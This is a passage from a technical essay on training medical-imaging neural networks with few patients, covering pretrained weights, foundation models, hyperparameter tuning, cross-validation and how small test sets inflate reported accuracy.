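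Their results also show that the number of images alone doesn't determine the benefit. On 10,000 images of lymph node tissue, ImageNet weights raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.944, a far larger gain than Raghu and colleagues found with half as many retinal photographs. Part of that gain may be due to the learning rate, which was the same low value for all starting weights. Low rates suit fine-tuning but can hold back a network that starts from random weights.

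### How many weights to adjust

With thousands of images, fine-tuning every weight has usually worked best. Raghu and colleagues found that fine-tuning all of ResNet-50 on 5,000 retinal images, with early stopping, beat training a classifier on frozen features. Mei and colleagues also got their best results by unfreezing all the layers, rather than only the top ten or none.

The order in which layers are trained can also matter. A new last layer starts with random weights, so its early errors can produce large, unhelpful gradients in the pretrained layers. Juodelyte and colleagues tried training the last layer alone before unfreezing the rest. This raised the average AUC on all seven datasets, by 0.002 to 0.029, when training started from ImageNet weights, but on only two when it started from RadImageNet weights.

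Li, Ghahremani and Wachinger (2025), in *Adapting Foundation Vision-Language Models to Medical Diagnosis via Query-Driven Expert Bridging*, compared several ways of adapting CLIP, a model pretrained on photographs and their captions, to chest radiographs. These are the AUCs for three of them:

| Radiograph collection | Linear classifier | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.759 |
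| MIMIC-CXR | 0.652 | 0.581 | 0.663 |
| NIH | 0.582 | 0.545 | 0.599 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 0.814 | 0.732 | 0.846 |
| COVIDx | 0.583 | 0.596 | 0.622 |

LoRA performed best of the three methods on every collection, and full fine-tuning clearly beat the linear classifier on only one. But an AUC of 0.545 on NIH radiographs is barely better than guessing, and Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network scored above 0.8 on NIH scans. Full fine-tuning was probably badly configured, so the comparison is weak evidence against it.

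*BrainDINO*, a foundation model pretrained on 6.6 million unlabelled slices of brain MRI, goes further by training as little as 0.6% of its weights for tasks other than outlining tumours. *BrainDINO* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat other pretrained models on every task, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

These comparisons don't settle what a hospital with 60 training patients should do, but the two-weight example suggests freezing most of the network, or using LoRA, unless the pretrained features suit the scans poorly. The number of weights to unfreeze is another hyperparameter. Hospitals normally choose it using validation patients, although some methods for adapting to a few examples don't use any.

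### A worked case: Alzheimer's disease

Li and Yang (2021), in *Comparison of machine learning approaches for enhancing Alzheimer’s disease classification*, trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy older people. They split 560 MRI scans from 81 people into 400 for training, 100 for validation and 60 for testing.

When the network started from random weights, its training loss fell but its validation loss rose, and validation accuracy was only 76%. Both losses fell when it started from pretrained weights, validation accuracy reached 97%, and it classified 57 of the 60 test scans correctly. The pretrained weights appear to have made gradient descent work much better.

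The size of the improvement is uncertain because Li and Yang shuffled the scans at random to form the validation set, and don't report keeping each person's scans together. People had seven scans on average. With a random split, if one of a person's seven scans is in the validation set, the chance that none of the other six is in the training set is less than 1 in 1,000, so the network could have scored well by recognising people. This applies to both starts, but pretrained features may make people easier to recognise, which would exaggerate the improvement.

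The pretrained weights came from Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*. They had trained their network on the same task, using one scan from each of 103 people in the same public database, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Some of Li and Yang's test patients may have been among those 103, in which case the network had already been trained on their diagnoses. Neither paper gives enough information to tell how many.

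The two runs probably differed in more than their starting weights. The time per epoch fell from 788 seconds to 123, and a second network that had not fitted into the computer's memory now did, but starting weights affect neither speed nor memory. Image size may explain the changes, since Yang and colleagues used scans of 110 × 110 × 110 points and Li and Yang's processed scans measured 182 × 218 × 182.

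A much simpler method also did well without pretraining. Li and Yang trained a linear support vector machine, which has a convex loss, on the brightness of selected points in the scans. It classified 90% of 60 test scans correctly. The difficulty of training a large network on 400 scans therefore explains the poor result from random weights better than a lack of information in the scans does.

### Foundation models with a few dozen patients

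*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the FOMO25 challenge, which tested pretrained models on as many patients as a single hospital might have. Most teams pretrained on a shared set of 60,529 unlabelled brain scans, and others used data of their choice. The teams then fine-tuned their models on small labelled sets from India and the United States, and the organisers tested the models on patients from Danish hospitals.

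The table compares the best model pretrained on the shared set with a network trained from scratch on the same labelled cases. The last column shows results for a network trained from scratch on Danish scans. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how well a predicted tumour outline overlaps the true one.

| Task | Labelled cases | From scratch | Best pretrained | From scratch on Danish scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
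| Detecting a stroke (AUC) | 21 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 (80 cases) |
| Outlining a meningioma (Dice) | 23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.24 (25 cases) |
| Estimating age (average error in years) | 200 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 13.1 (200 cases) |

For stroke, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 21 foreign patients outperformed a model trained without pretraining on 80 local patients. This is the most direct evidence that better starting weights can help a hospital with a few dozen labelled scans more than several times as many labels would. The Dice score of 0.26 is still poor in absolute terms, and means the predicted outline mostly misses the lesion.

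The table makes pretraining look somewhat better than it is, because it shows the best of ten entries for each task, chosen after the test. A different team won each task, and the winner for stroke had an average error of 17.6 years in estimating age, worse than the network trained from scratch. Teams could also check their models against Danish validation patients as often as they liked. For stroke and age, the network trained from scratch had 90 million weights, and Raghu and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller one might have done better.

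A study of Nigerian patients had a less encouraging result. In *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI*, Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy controls, with 75 to 80 patients depending on the type of scan. Each round of cross-validation left about four-fifths of the patients for training, as many as the imaginary hospital has. The researchers compared linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of four foundation models with a network trained from scratch.

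| Type of MRI scan | Patients | Accuracy, best frozen model | Accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | 79 | 39% | 51% |
| T2-weighted | 80 | 40% | 46% |
| Both | 75 | 43% | 53% |
| FLAIR | 80 | 45% | 47% |

With both T1 and T2 scans, three of the four frozen models predicted dementia for almost everyone. However, the network trained from scratch had a statistically significant lead only on T1 scans, and only over three of the four models. On two of the four types of input, one frozen model had a slightly higher AUC than the network trained from scratch.

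That network may also have outperformed the others by relying on a shortcut. Its heatmaps highlighted one side edge of the image, where there should be no sign of disease, and the controls were on average about 30 years younger than the patients. Akinmuleya and colleagues suspect a shortcut but did not test for one directly. The frozen models' failure is surprising given the age gap, because ageing visibly changes the brain and should have made the controls easy to identify. Their failure may therefore be partly due to how the linear classifiers were trained, as well as to the scanners, which were much weaker than those used for most pretraining data.

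Fine-tuning may explain the difference between the two studies. The FOMO25 teams could adjust any number of weights, whereas the Nigerian study adjusted only the last layer and did not try LoRA. *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* (2025) also reports that its model outperformed supervised learning on four brain MRI tasks, even with only 20% of the labelled training data.

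More labelled data still helps after pretraining. In one prediction task in *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (2026), the average error of the best pretrained model fell from 6.1 with 8 labelled examples to 4.1 with 32 and 3.4 with 128.

### When the source doesn't match the scans

To measure negative transfer, researchers must train the same network from both pretrained and random weights, using the same patients and several seeds for each. They must compare the results on held-out patients because the training loss is likely to be low either way.

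Pretrained weights sometimes perform worse than random ones after full fine-tuning, but the measured differences are mostly small. On chest radiographs, Raghu and colleagues found that ImageNet weights lowered ResNet-50's AUC for three of five findings, by 0.003 to 0.011, which is within the variation between runs. On 480 thyroid images, Juodelyte and colleagues got an AUC of 0.627 with RadImageNet weights and 0.643 with random ones, but the results varied by 0.08 to 0.09 between test groups. RadImageNet weights beat random ones on their other six datasets.

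Pretraining on large medical datasets makes negative transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out. Across the three FOMO25 tasks, 16 of the 19 pretrained models ranked above the network trained from scratch, but on the stroke task alone, six of the 19 had a lower AUC than that network. The Nigerian results suggest that freezing the pretrained weights raises the risk, because training on the hospital's own scans then can't correct features that fit those scans poorly.

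A mismatch can also stay hidden until the network is tested on unfamiliar data. *Source Matters* (2024) found that ImageNet and RadImageNet weights gave similar AUCs on familiar data, but the networks relied on shortcuts to different degrees. In a CT experiment with a tag as the shortcut, the AUC on unfamiliar data fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet weights and to 0.22 for RadImageNet weights. An AUC of 0.02 means the network ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round. On chest radiographs, networks with either set of weights relied on image noise to a similar degree, so medical pretraining gave no protection there.

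### Where the pretrained weights come from

Pretraining uses the same kind of gradient update that overfits 60 scans from a random start, but applies it to thousands to millions of images and learns features that make those scans more useful. This suggests that much of the trouble with small datasets comes from missing information, which pretraining supplies from other patients or from photographs. Another method could start from the same weights, though, and might use the 60 scans better than SGD does. A fair test of such a method against SGD should at least start SGD from pretrained weights, as Purkayastha and colleagues did with the comparison network in their neuroblastoma study.

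Pretrained weights also create a new way for test patients to leak into training. Foundation models are often pretrained on public collections, and FOMO25's shared pretraining set combined 16 of them. A hospital that tests such a model on a public dataset may be testing it on patients from the pretraining data. If pretraining used no labels, the network wasn't trained on their diagnoses, but it may still have features that fit their scans unusually well. If pretraining used labels, as in the Alzheimer's case, the test score can be badly inflated.

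Munk and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the Danish test scans private. The imaginary hospital's 20 test patients are probably safe for the same reason, unless the hospital has contributed scans to a public archive. The hospital can check whether it is listed as a source of the pretraining data, but checking individual patients is often impossible. The RadImageNet team, for instance, deliberately kept no link between the images and the patients' identities.

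## Tuning and testing with few held-out patients

Early stopping, weight decay and freezing pretrained layers all have settings to choose. The imaginary hospital has 20 validation patients for choosing them and 20 test patients for evaluating the finished network. Stember and Shalu are right that SGD depends on this kind of tuning. How much that matters depends on how much good settings improve a network and how reliably the hospital can identify them with so few patients.

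### How much the settings matter

In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) compared ten methods designed for small datasets with an ordinary network trained on cross-entropy loss. Four of their five image collections had 500 to 600 labelled images, and the fifth, of birds, had about 6,000. For each method and collection, they trained on about 60% of the labelled images and used the rest to compare 100 or 250 combinations of settings. They then retrained with the best combination on all the labelled images and tested on at least 1,900 others. To average out luck, they ran the search three times and trained ten networks with the best settings from each search.

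They also trained the ordinary network with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the usual values for large datasets. The table shows the settings found in one of the three searches, and the average accuracy across categories:

| Images | Tuned learning rate | Tuned weight decay | Accuracy, usual settings | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
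| Everyday objects | 0.0046 | 0.0053 | 46.5% | 55.2% | 58.0% |
| Birds | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 53.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin lesions | 0.0007 | 0.0416 | 57.3% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| Satellite images | 0.0048 | 0.0631 | 83.5% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Medieval handwriting | 0.0018 | 0.0181 | 48.1% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Average | | | 57.7% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Tuning raised the ordinary network's average accuracy by 12.5 points. Only one of the ten specialised methods, Harmonic Networks, clearly beat the tuned network. It builds its filters from fixed wave patterns and learns only how to combine them. Every method in the benchmark used SGD, so none of these gains required replacing the optimiser.

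The tuned learning rates were 20 to 145 times lower than usual, and the weight decays were 22 to 631 times stronger. A hospital that copies its settings from work on large datasets can therefore expect poor results. Copying from another small dataset is also risky, since the best weight decay for satellite images was 28 times that for birds. Brigato and colleagues also found that the best combinations of settings were close to ones that made training diverge.

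A new method can look better than it is if the ordinary network it is compared with was tuned carelessly. In two earlier papers, ordinary networks scored 37% and 52% on the bird images, while the proposed methods scored 44.5% and 67.6%. When Brigato and colleagues tuned ordinary networks with the same architectures, the networks scored 66% and 71%, each higher than the corresponding new method.

The benchmark had about 200 or more validation images per collection, but tuning on them still sometimes led to poor settings. On the collection of everyday objects, the settings chosen for one method using the validation images were about five percentage points less accurate than the best settings from a separate search scored directly on the 10,000 test images. Brigato and colleagues suspect that either the first search missed the best settings or the validation images were a poor guide to them.

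### What 20 patients can tell

If a network's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n patients has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 9 percentage points with 20 held-out patients and 4 with 100. Getting 16 of 20 patients right gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%, and getting 80 of 100 right gives 71% to 87%. These intervals use Wilson's method, which André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found the most reliable for accuracy with 25 or fewer cases.

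The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when a network makes no mistakes. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate e could be while still leaving a 5% chance of no errors in 20 patients:

(1 − e)²⁰ = 0.05, so e = 0.14

A network that classifies all 20 test patients correctly could therefore misclassify up to 14% of future patients. With 100 patients and no errors, the upper limit is 3%. Reports of a perfect score, such as the one Stember and Shalu gave for their evolved network, should include this limit.

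Doctors usually care more about the network's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, than about overall accuracy. Only ten of the hospital's 20 test patients have the disease. Even if the network detects all ten, it could miss up to 26% of future cases.

André and colleagues studied these errors in 19 trained models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. With ten cases, the typical confidence interval for accuracy was about 50 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points took about 250 cases, which agrees with the formula above for a true accuracy of 80%. For outlining an organ or tumour, only about 50 cases were needed for an equally narrow interval (0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale), because each outline gets a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong.

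All of these intervals assume that the test patients are a random sample of the patients the network will be used on. They don't account for how results might change with a different scanner or hospital, or if the network were retrained with a different random seed.

### Picking the winner of a search

A validation score becomes less trustworthy when the hospital uses it to choose between settings. Suppose that every setting gives a network with a true accuracy of 80%, and that the networks make their mistakes independently. The hospital scores each one on its 20 validation patients and keeps the best:

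| Settings tried | Average score of the winner | Chance that at least one scores 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 87% | 3% |
| 10 | 93% | 11% |
| 100 | 98% | 69% |

The best-scoring setting's true accuracy is still 80% in every row. With 100 validation patients, the best of 100 settings would score about 89% on average, so the larger validation set only halves the overestimate.

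In practice, networks trained with different settings don't make independent mistakes. Learning rates of 0.002 and 0.003 produce similar networks from the same training patients, and nearly all the networks may misclassify a patient whose disease looks unusual. Suppose the 100 settings fall into ten groups, and the networks in each group make identical predictions. The search then amounts to trying ten settings, and the chance of a perfect score falls from 69% to 11%. But the winner's average score falls only from 98% to 93%, so it is still considerably exaggerated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect among networks that classify photographs. Because those networks are highly similar, researchers can reuse a test set more often before its scores become misleading.

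Testing on new patients will correct an exaggerated score, but it can't help if the hospital has picked the wrong setting. If one setting is truly 80% accurate and another 60%, and their mistakes are independent, the better one has an 89% chance of scoring higher on 20 validation patients. That chance falls to 58% if the other setting is 75% accurate. The hospital can therefore use its validation patients to avoid bad settings, but not to fine-tune good ones. It would do better to compare a few widely spaced values, such as weight decays of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, than to search through a hundred.

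Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, tested whether tuning works when the validation set is no larger than the training set. Many earlier benchmarks had used far larger validation sets, which no hospital short of labels would do. For each collection of medical images, the study gave each of 16 training methods the same computing time to search for good settings. Accuracy on separate test images rose fairly steadily as the searches went on.

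They then compared tuning with borrowing settings that had worked on another dataset, which let them add the validation images to the training set. Tuning beat two sets of borrowed settings in 22 of 33 comparisons. In the rest, tuning was at most 7 points worse, whereas borrowed settings were up to 35 points worse than tuning and in one case made training diverge.

This is good evidence that it is worth giving up some training data for tuning, at least with hundreds of labelled images. The validation sets held 235 to 600 images, more than ten times the hospital's 20 validation patients. With only 20 patients, the hospital should still be able to detect a setting that lowers performance by 35 points, but most of the differences that Huang and colleagues measured were much smaller.

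### From one split to nested cross-validation

The hospital can get more out of its 100 patients by using each one for different purposes at different times. Whatever procedure it uses, it should divide the data by patient to avoid the inflated scores that Yagis and colleagues found. It should also keep the proportion of diseased patients similar in each group. Neither step adds computing time.

In five-fold cross-validation, the hospital divides the patients into five groups of 20. For each setting, it trains a network on four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating until each group has been the test group once. Every patient then has a prediction from a network that did not train on them. With ten settings, the hospital trains 50 networks. It picks the setting with the best score and uses it to train one more network on all 100 patients.

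Choosing between settings with 100 patients is clearly better than with 20. But the chosen setting's score is still too high, because the hospital used the same patients to choose the setting and to score it.

One solution is to set aside 20 test patients at the start and run the cross-validation on the other 80. Selection then doesn't bias the test score, but the score is based on 20 people, whose data can't be used for training or tuning.

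Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search inside each fold:

- The hospital sets aside one group of 20 patients and divides the other 80 into five groups of 16.
- It runs ordinary cross-validation on the 80 patients, which takes 50 networks for ten settings.
- It trains a network on all 80 with the winning setting and tests it on the 20 patients it set aside.
- It repeats these steps with each of the other four groups set aside, for a total of 255 networks.

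Each patient now has a prediction from a network that was tuned and trained without that patient's data. The five searches may choose different settings, so the score from these predictions measures the whole procedure of tuning and training rather than any single network. To get a network for clinical use, the hospital runs the search once more on all 100 patients, which means training another 51 networks.

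| Procedure, with ten settings | Networks trained | Patients behind the final score | Does selection inflate the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validation set and one test set | 10 | 20 | No |
| Cross-validation alone | 51 | 100 | Yes |
| Cross-validation, then a test set | 51 | 20 | No |
| Nested cross-validation | 306 | 100 | Hardly |

If each network takes 20 minutes to train, cross-validation takes 17 hours and nested cross-validation a little over four days. For a small network and a few dozen scans, that is usually a modest amount of computing time for a score based on five times as many patients.

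A cross-validation score is less precise than the number of patients suggests, because the networks trained on different folds share most of their training patients. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, put the error at about 10 percentage points either way for 100 brain-imaging samples, compared with 8 from the simple formula at 80% accuracy. Researchers often calculate a standard error from the spread of scores across folds instead, but Varoquaux found that this strongly underestimates the real error.

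### How held-out patients leak into training

These procedures work only if the held-out patients do not influence the network being tested. Information about them can leak in through steps that don't look like training.

A common example is selecting features before splitting the data. Suppose the hospital measures a million yes/no features on each scan, none of them related to the disease. Among 100 patients, the best feature will match or reverse about 74 of the labels by chance. If the hospital picks that feature using all 100 patients and then runs cross-validation, the feature will score about 74% on the held-out patients, because their labels were already used to select it. On new patients it will score 50%. The hospital would have discovered this by repeating the selection within each fold, using only that fold's training patients.

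The same rule applies to anything else calculated from the data, such as the average brightness used to standardise the scans. The hospital should calculate this average from the training patients only and then apply it to the others. Standardising usually leaks much less information than feature selection because it doesn't use the labels.

Early stopping is easy to overlook when separating tuning from testing. If the hospital stops each network at the epoch with the best score on the held-out fold, that score is no longer independent, because it was used to choose the epoch. The hospital can instead choose the number of epochs in the inner search, along with the other settings. It can also use the result to decide how long to train the final network, which has no held-out patients left for early stopping. The hospital also needs to use the inner search to choose the cut-off for calling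 a scan positive.

Information from the test set can also leak through the people who use it. Suppose the network gets 14 of the 20 test patients right, and the hospital adjusts the weight decay and tests it again on the same patients. The test set has become a second validation set. After ten rounds, the best score is subject to the same exaggeration as the winner of ten settings, even if nobody trained on a test patient. The hospital should therefore settle on the network, the cut-off and the measure of success before it looks at the test results, and report whatever it finds.

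### How much selection inflates real scores

In *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2026) measured the effect of model selection on performance estimates in 32 public datasets with 114 to 969 cases each. He set aside half of each dataset and used the other half to run several procedures that each chose a model and estimated its performance. He then compared each estimate with the chosen model's score on the half he had set aside. He repeated this ten times for each dataset.

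| Procedure | Estimated AUC | AUC on the unused half | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 |
| The same, repeated five times | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, then a held-out set | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 |

An exaggeration of 0.092 is large when the true AUC is 0.16 above guessing. The exaggeration tended to be larger in smaller datasets, and it reached 0.13 in some versions of the procedure. Nested cross-validation and a held-out set both removed it on average, but scores from the held-out set varied somewhat more from one split to the next.

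Demircioğlu also ran the experiment on 110 datasets with few features, most of them easier to classify, and found an average exaggeration of only 0.008. Selection exaggerates performance most when the signal is weak and there are many ways to fit it by chance, as when a hospital looks for a faint sign of disease. The models were classical ones such as random forests and logistic regression, so the problem comes from selection in general and not from SGD in particular, though the exact figures may not hold for neural networks. Demircioğlu still considers simple cross-validation a valid way to choose settings, as long as nobody reports the winning score as the expected performance.

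A small test set can produce impressive results even without any selection. Many small studies had reported that a computer could recognise depression from a brain scan with an accuracy of 80% or more, but in a competition with 2,240 participants' scans, 49 teams managed only 60% to 65%. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) investigated this discrepancy in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*.

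Flint and colleagues used scans of 1,868 people from the competition, half of them with depression. A simple linear classifier had an accuracy of 61% on the full dataset. They then varied the sizes of the training and test sets separately, drawing 1,000 random samples at each size:

| Number of people | Accuracy when this is the size of the test set | Accuracy when this is the size of the training set |
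|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% to 95% | 32% to 69% |
| 100 | 51% to 79% | 51% to 70% |

In the middle column, a single classifier trained on 1,254 people was used for every test, so the whole range comes from which people were in the test set. With 20 test subjects, it scored 70% or more about 30% of the time, close to the 28% that the binomial formula predicts for a true accuracy of 61%.

In the last column, every classifier was tested on 300 people. Classifiers trained on only 20 people were often bad, but none appeared to be 95% accurate. Flint and colleagues concluded that small test sets were the main reason for the inflated results. Chance makes scores too low as often as too high, but researchers are less likely to publish the low ones.

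They also found no improvement in performance beyond 30 training subjects. That probably reflects how little a linear classifier can learn about depression from these scans, and it does not show that 30 patients are generally enough. The separation of the two effects is more widely useful, because a hospital with few patients has trouble both training a good network and finding out whether it has one. Changing the optimiser could only help with the training.

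Small test sets are still common. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether a hazy nodule on a lung scan is an invasive cancer. The median test set had about 90 nodules. If half were invasive and a network detected 80% of those, the 95% margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 12 percentage points either way. Some patients have several nodules, so the number of patients may be even lower.

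Nine of the 22 studies tested their models on outside patients, although a table in the review counts only six. The average AUC was 0.91 in the externally tested studies and 0.92 in the others, which is mildly reassuring. But all the external tests used patients from the same part of the world as the training data, and several only used patients from a later period.

Studies with fewer than 150 test nodules reported higher specificity (the share of non-invasive nodules correctly identified) than larger studies, 92% against 80%, but lower sensitivity, 71% against 87%. Dong and colleagues think the smaller studies fitted their cut-offs too closely to their own data. They also estimate that the average reported sensitivity is about three percentage points too high because some negative results were never published.

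### Claims that one method beats another

Showing that one training method is better than another takes more evidence than showing that a network works, because the difference between two good methods is usually small. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 papers on outlining organs and lesions from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Only one reported confidence intervals, but the team could approximate them for 77 papers from the published averages. The typical interval was 0.03 wide on the 0-to-1 Dice scale, three times the typical gap between the best method and the runner-up.

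*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that added 126 classification papers, estimated the probability that each paper's winning method was really no better than the second-best. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier work. The probability that the claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the others, and it exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers.

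These estimates depend on how often two methods get the same patients right, which papers rarely report. The team had to use typical values from other datasets, but the conclusion held with higher and lower ones. The median classification paper claimed an improvement of one percentage point on 500 test images, but supporting a difference that small would take at least eight times as many images.

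With 20 test patients, the hospital can detect only very large differences between networks. When two networks classify the same 20 people, only the patients they disagree about help to show which is better. If they disagree about five and the new network is right about four of those, it might score 17 out of 20 against 14 for SGD, a lead of 15 points. But two equally good networks that disagreed about five patients would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time. The smallest lead that would meet the conventional 5% threshold is 30 points, with six disagreements and the new network right in all of them.

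Nested cross-validation can detect smaller differences because it tests on all 100 patients. If the networks disagreed about 20 of them, a 15–5 split, a lead of 10 points, would pass the same threshold. That figure is slightly optimistic because the folds share training patients. The comparison would also be fair only if the hospital tuned both methods with equal care. In the benchmark by Brigato and colleagues, tuning alone added 12.5 points, enough to make untuned SGD score below a method that is no better.

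## Tuning without a validation set

A hospital can choose SGD's settings without a validation set, although Stember and Shalu count the need for one against SGD. Comparing scores on held-out patients is one way to choose them, but the scores are noisy with only 20 patients. The hospital can instead judge the settings by results on the training set, learn some of them during training, or take them from rules developed on other datasets. It can also keep a pretrained network frozen, which leaves few settings to choose.

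### Choosing settings from the training runs

*Twin* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2024) describes how to choose the learning rate and weight decay. The hospital trains one network for every combination on a grid, using all the patients outside the test set. If any networks classify more than 99% of the training examples correctly, the hospital keeps whichever of them has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If none do, it keeps the network with the lowest training loss.

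The imaginary hospital could now train on 80 patients, because it no longer holds back 20 for validation. Suppose six runs gave these invented results:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Training patients correct | Training loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.020 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.050 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.001 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.040 | 15 |
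| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.003 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.690 | 2 |

The last network has the smallest norm, but it has learned almost nothing, so the 99% rule excludes it. Of the other five, the hospital keeps the network with a norm of 15. If it had chosen by training loss, it would have kept the one with a norm of 38.

Training loss is a poor guide for choosing among networks that already fit every patient, because enlarging a network's weights can lower the loss without changing any diagnosis. In a simple three-layer network, doubling all the weights multiplies every output by eight. If a patient's correct diagnosis scored 2 higher than the wrong one, it now scores 16 higher, and the patient's loss falls from 0.13 to about 0.0000001.

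Brigato and Mougiakakou combine a theorem about such networks with a pattern they saw in their experiments. When they plotted the test loss of each network on a grid against its training loss, the points often formed a U, which they describe with the formula

L_test = B·L_train^β + V·L_train^(−v) + E

The first term shrinks as a network learns, the second grows as it overfits, and E is an error that no setting removes. With B = 1, V = 0.01 and both exponents equal to 1, the test loss above E falls from 1.01 at a training loss of 1 to 0.20 at 0.1, then rises back to 1.01 at 0.01. Plotted against training loss, the test loss therefore forms a U. On the left side, where the networks fit every example, the weight norm rises as the training loss falls, so a small norm indicates a low test loss. On the right side, a low training loss indicates a low test loss.

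Brigato and Mougiakakou acknowledge that the formula is an assumption based on experiments. Across 37 combinations of dataset and network, it explained a median of 96% of the variation in test loss (on a logarithmic scale), but the mean was 79%, so some of the fits were poor.

### How Twin compares with a validation set

On the same 37 combinations, Twin's choice was on average 1.3 percentage points away from the accuracy of the best setting on the grid, as judged by the test set. The comparison with ordinary tuning on small datasets used four of the five image collections from the earlier benchmark by Brigato and colleagues. These are the average accuracies:

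| Network | Tuned on validation images | Twin | Best setting, judged by test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69.2% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 73.7% | 75.6% | 75.9% |

With Twin, ResNet-50 scored about four points higher than with validation-based tuning on both skin lesions and medieval handwriting and one point higher on birds, but one point lower on satellite images. The validation figures come from the earlier benchmark, which retrained its final networks on all the labelled images, so Twin's lead comes from better settings rather than extra training data. Differences of around a point mean little, though, because the two studies don't match perfectly. On satellite images, the earlier result of 90.6% is higher than the supposedly best possible 90.2%.

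The medical test used 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, with roughly 800 to 100,000 images per task. Twin averaged 83.1%, against 83.2% for tuning on the validation images. Twin did better on six tasks, including breast ultrasound (85.9% against 85.3%), and tied on one. Its largest loss was on pneumonia, where it scored 89.3% against 92.5%. Twin still has an advantage where labels are expensive, because it doesn't need the validation sets, which took up about a tenth of the images.

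If a hospital has 80 training patients, a single mistake lowers training accuracy to 98.75%, so the 99% threshold in effect requires 100%. In Brigato and Mougiakakou's experiments, requiring 100% raised the average gap to the best setting from 1.3 to 3.9 points. The increase may be smaller with 80 patients, because the approximation they blame for it gets worse as the training set grows.

Pretrained weights are a more serious difficulty, because a hospital with few patients will usually want them. When Brigato and Mougiakakou started from ImageNet weights, Twin's choice was up to about five points worse than the best setting on datasets that resembled ImageNet in their categories or features, including skin lesions. They reduced the gap to a point or less by stopping all but 12% of the runs early. But early stopping lowered ResNeXt-101's result by 5.2 points when it started from random weights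 on a grid of 36 runs. The hospital would have to judge in advance how much its scans resemble photographs.

Twin also does not tune other settings, such as augmentation strength and the number of layers to freeze. However, randomly removing 80% of the runs from its grid raised the median distance from the best setting only from 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a hospital could try 20 combinations instead of 100.

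### Learning the strength of weight decay

The hospital can't learn the strength of weight decay by minimising the penalised training loss, because that loss is always lowest with no penalty. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, use a Bayesian measure instead. They treat the penalty as a prior, which is an assumption about how far each weight is likely to lie from some central value. The prior is a bell curve with variance λ, and a smaller λ means stronger weight decay.

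The evidence for a value of λ is the probability of the training labels, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. Suppose a model has a single weight, centred on zero, and we measure it once with a noise variance of 1 and get 3. The evidence is then the height at 3 of a bell curve with variance λ + 1:

- With λ = 0, the weight must be zero, a reading of 3 is very unlikely, and the evidence is 0.004.
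- With λ = 8, the evidence is 0.081, its highest value.
- With λ = 99, the prior spreads over many weights that fit badly, and the evidence falls to 0.038.

The evidence therefore penalises a prior that is too loose as well as one that is too strict, without any held-out data. For a neural network, nobody can compute the average over all possible weights, so Harvey and colleagues use a lower bound:

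ln p(labels) ≥ E_q[Σ ln p(yᵢ | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Here q is a bell curve around the network's current weights, with the same width for every weight. The first term measures how well networks drawn from q predict the n training labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. Training adjusts the weights, the width of q and λ together to maximise the bound. If the prior is centred on pretrained weights, the best λ at each step is the variance of q plus the average squared distance of the weights from their pretrained values.

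### Why the ordinary bound underfits

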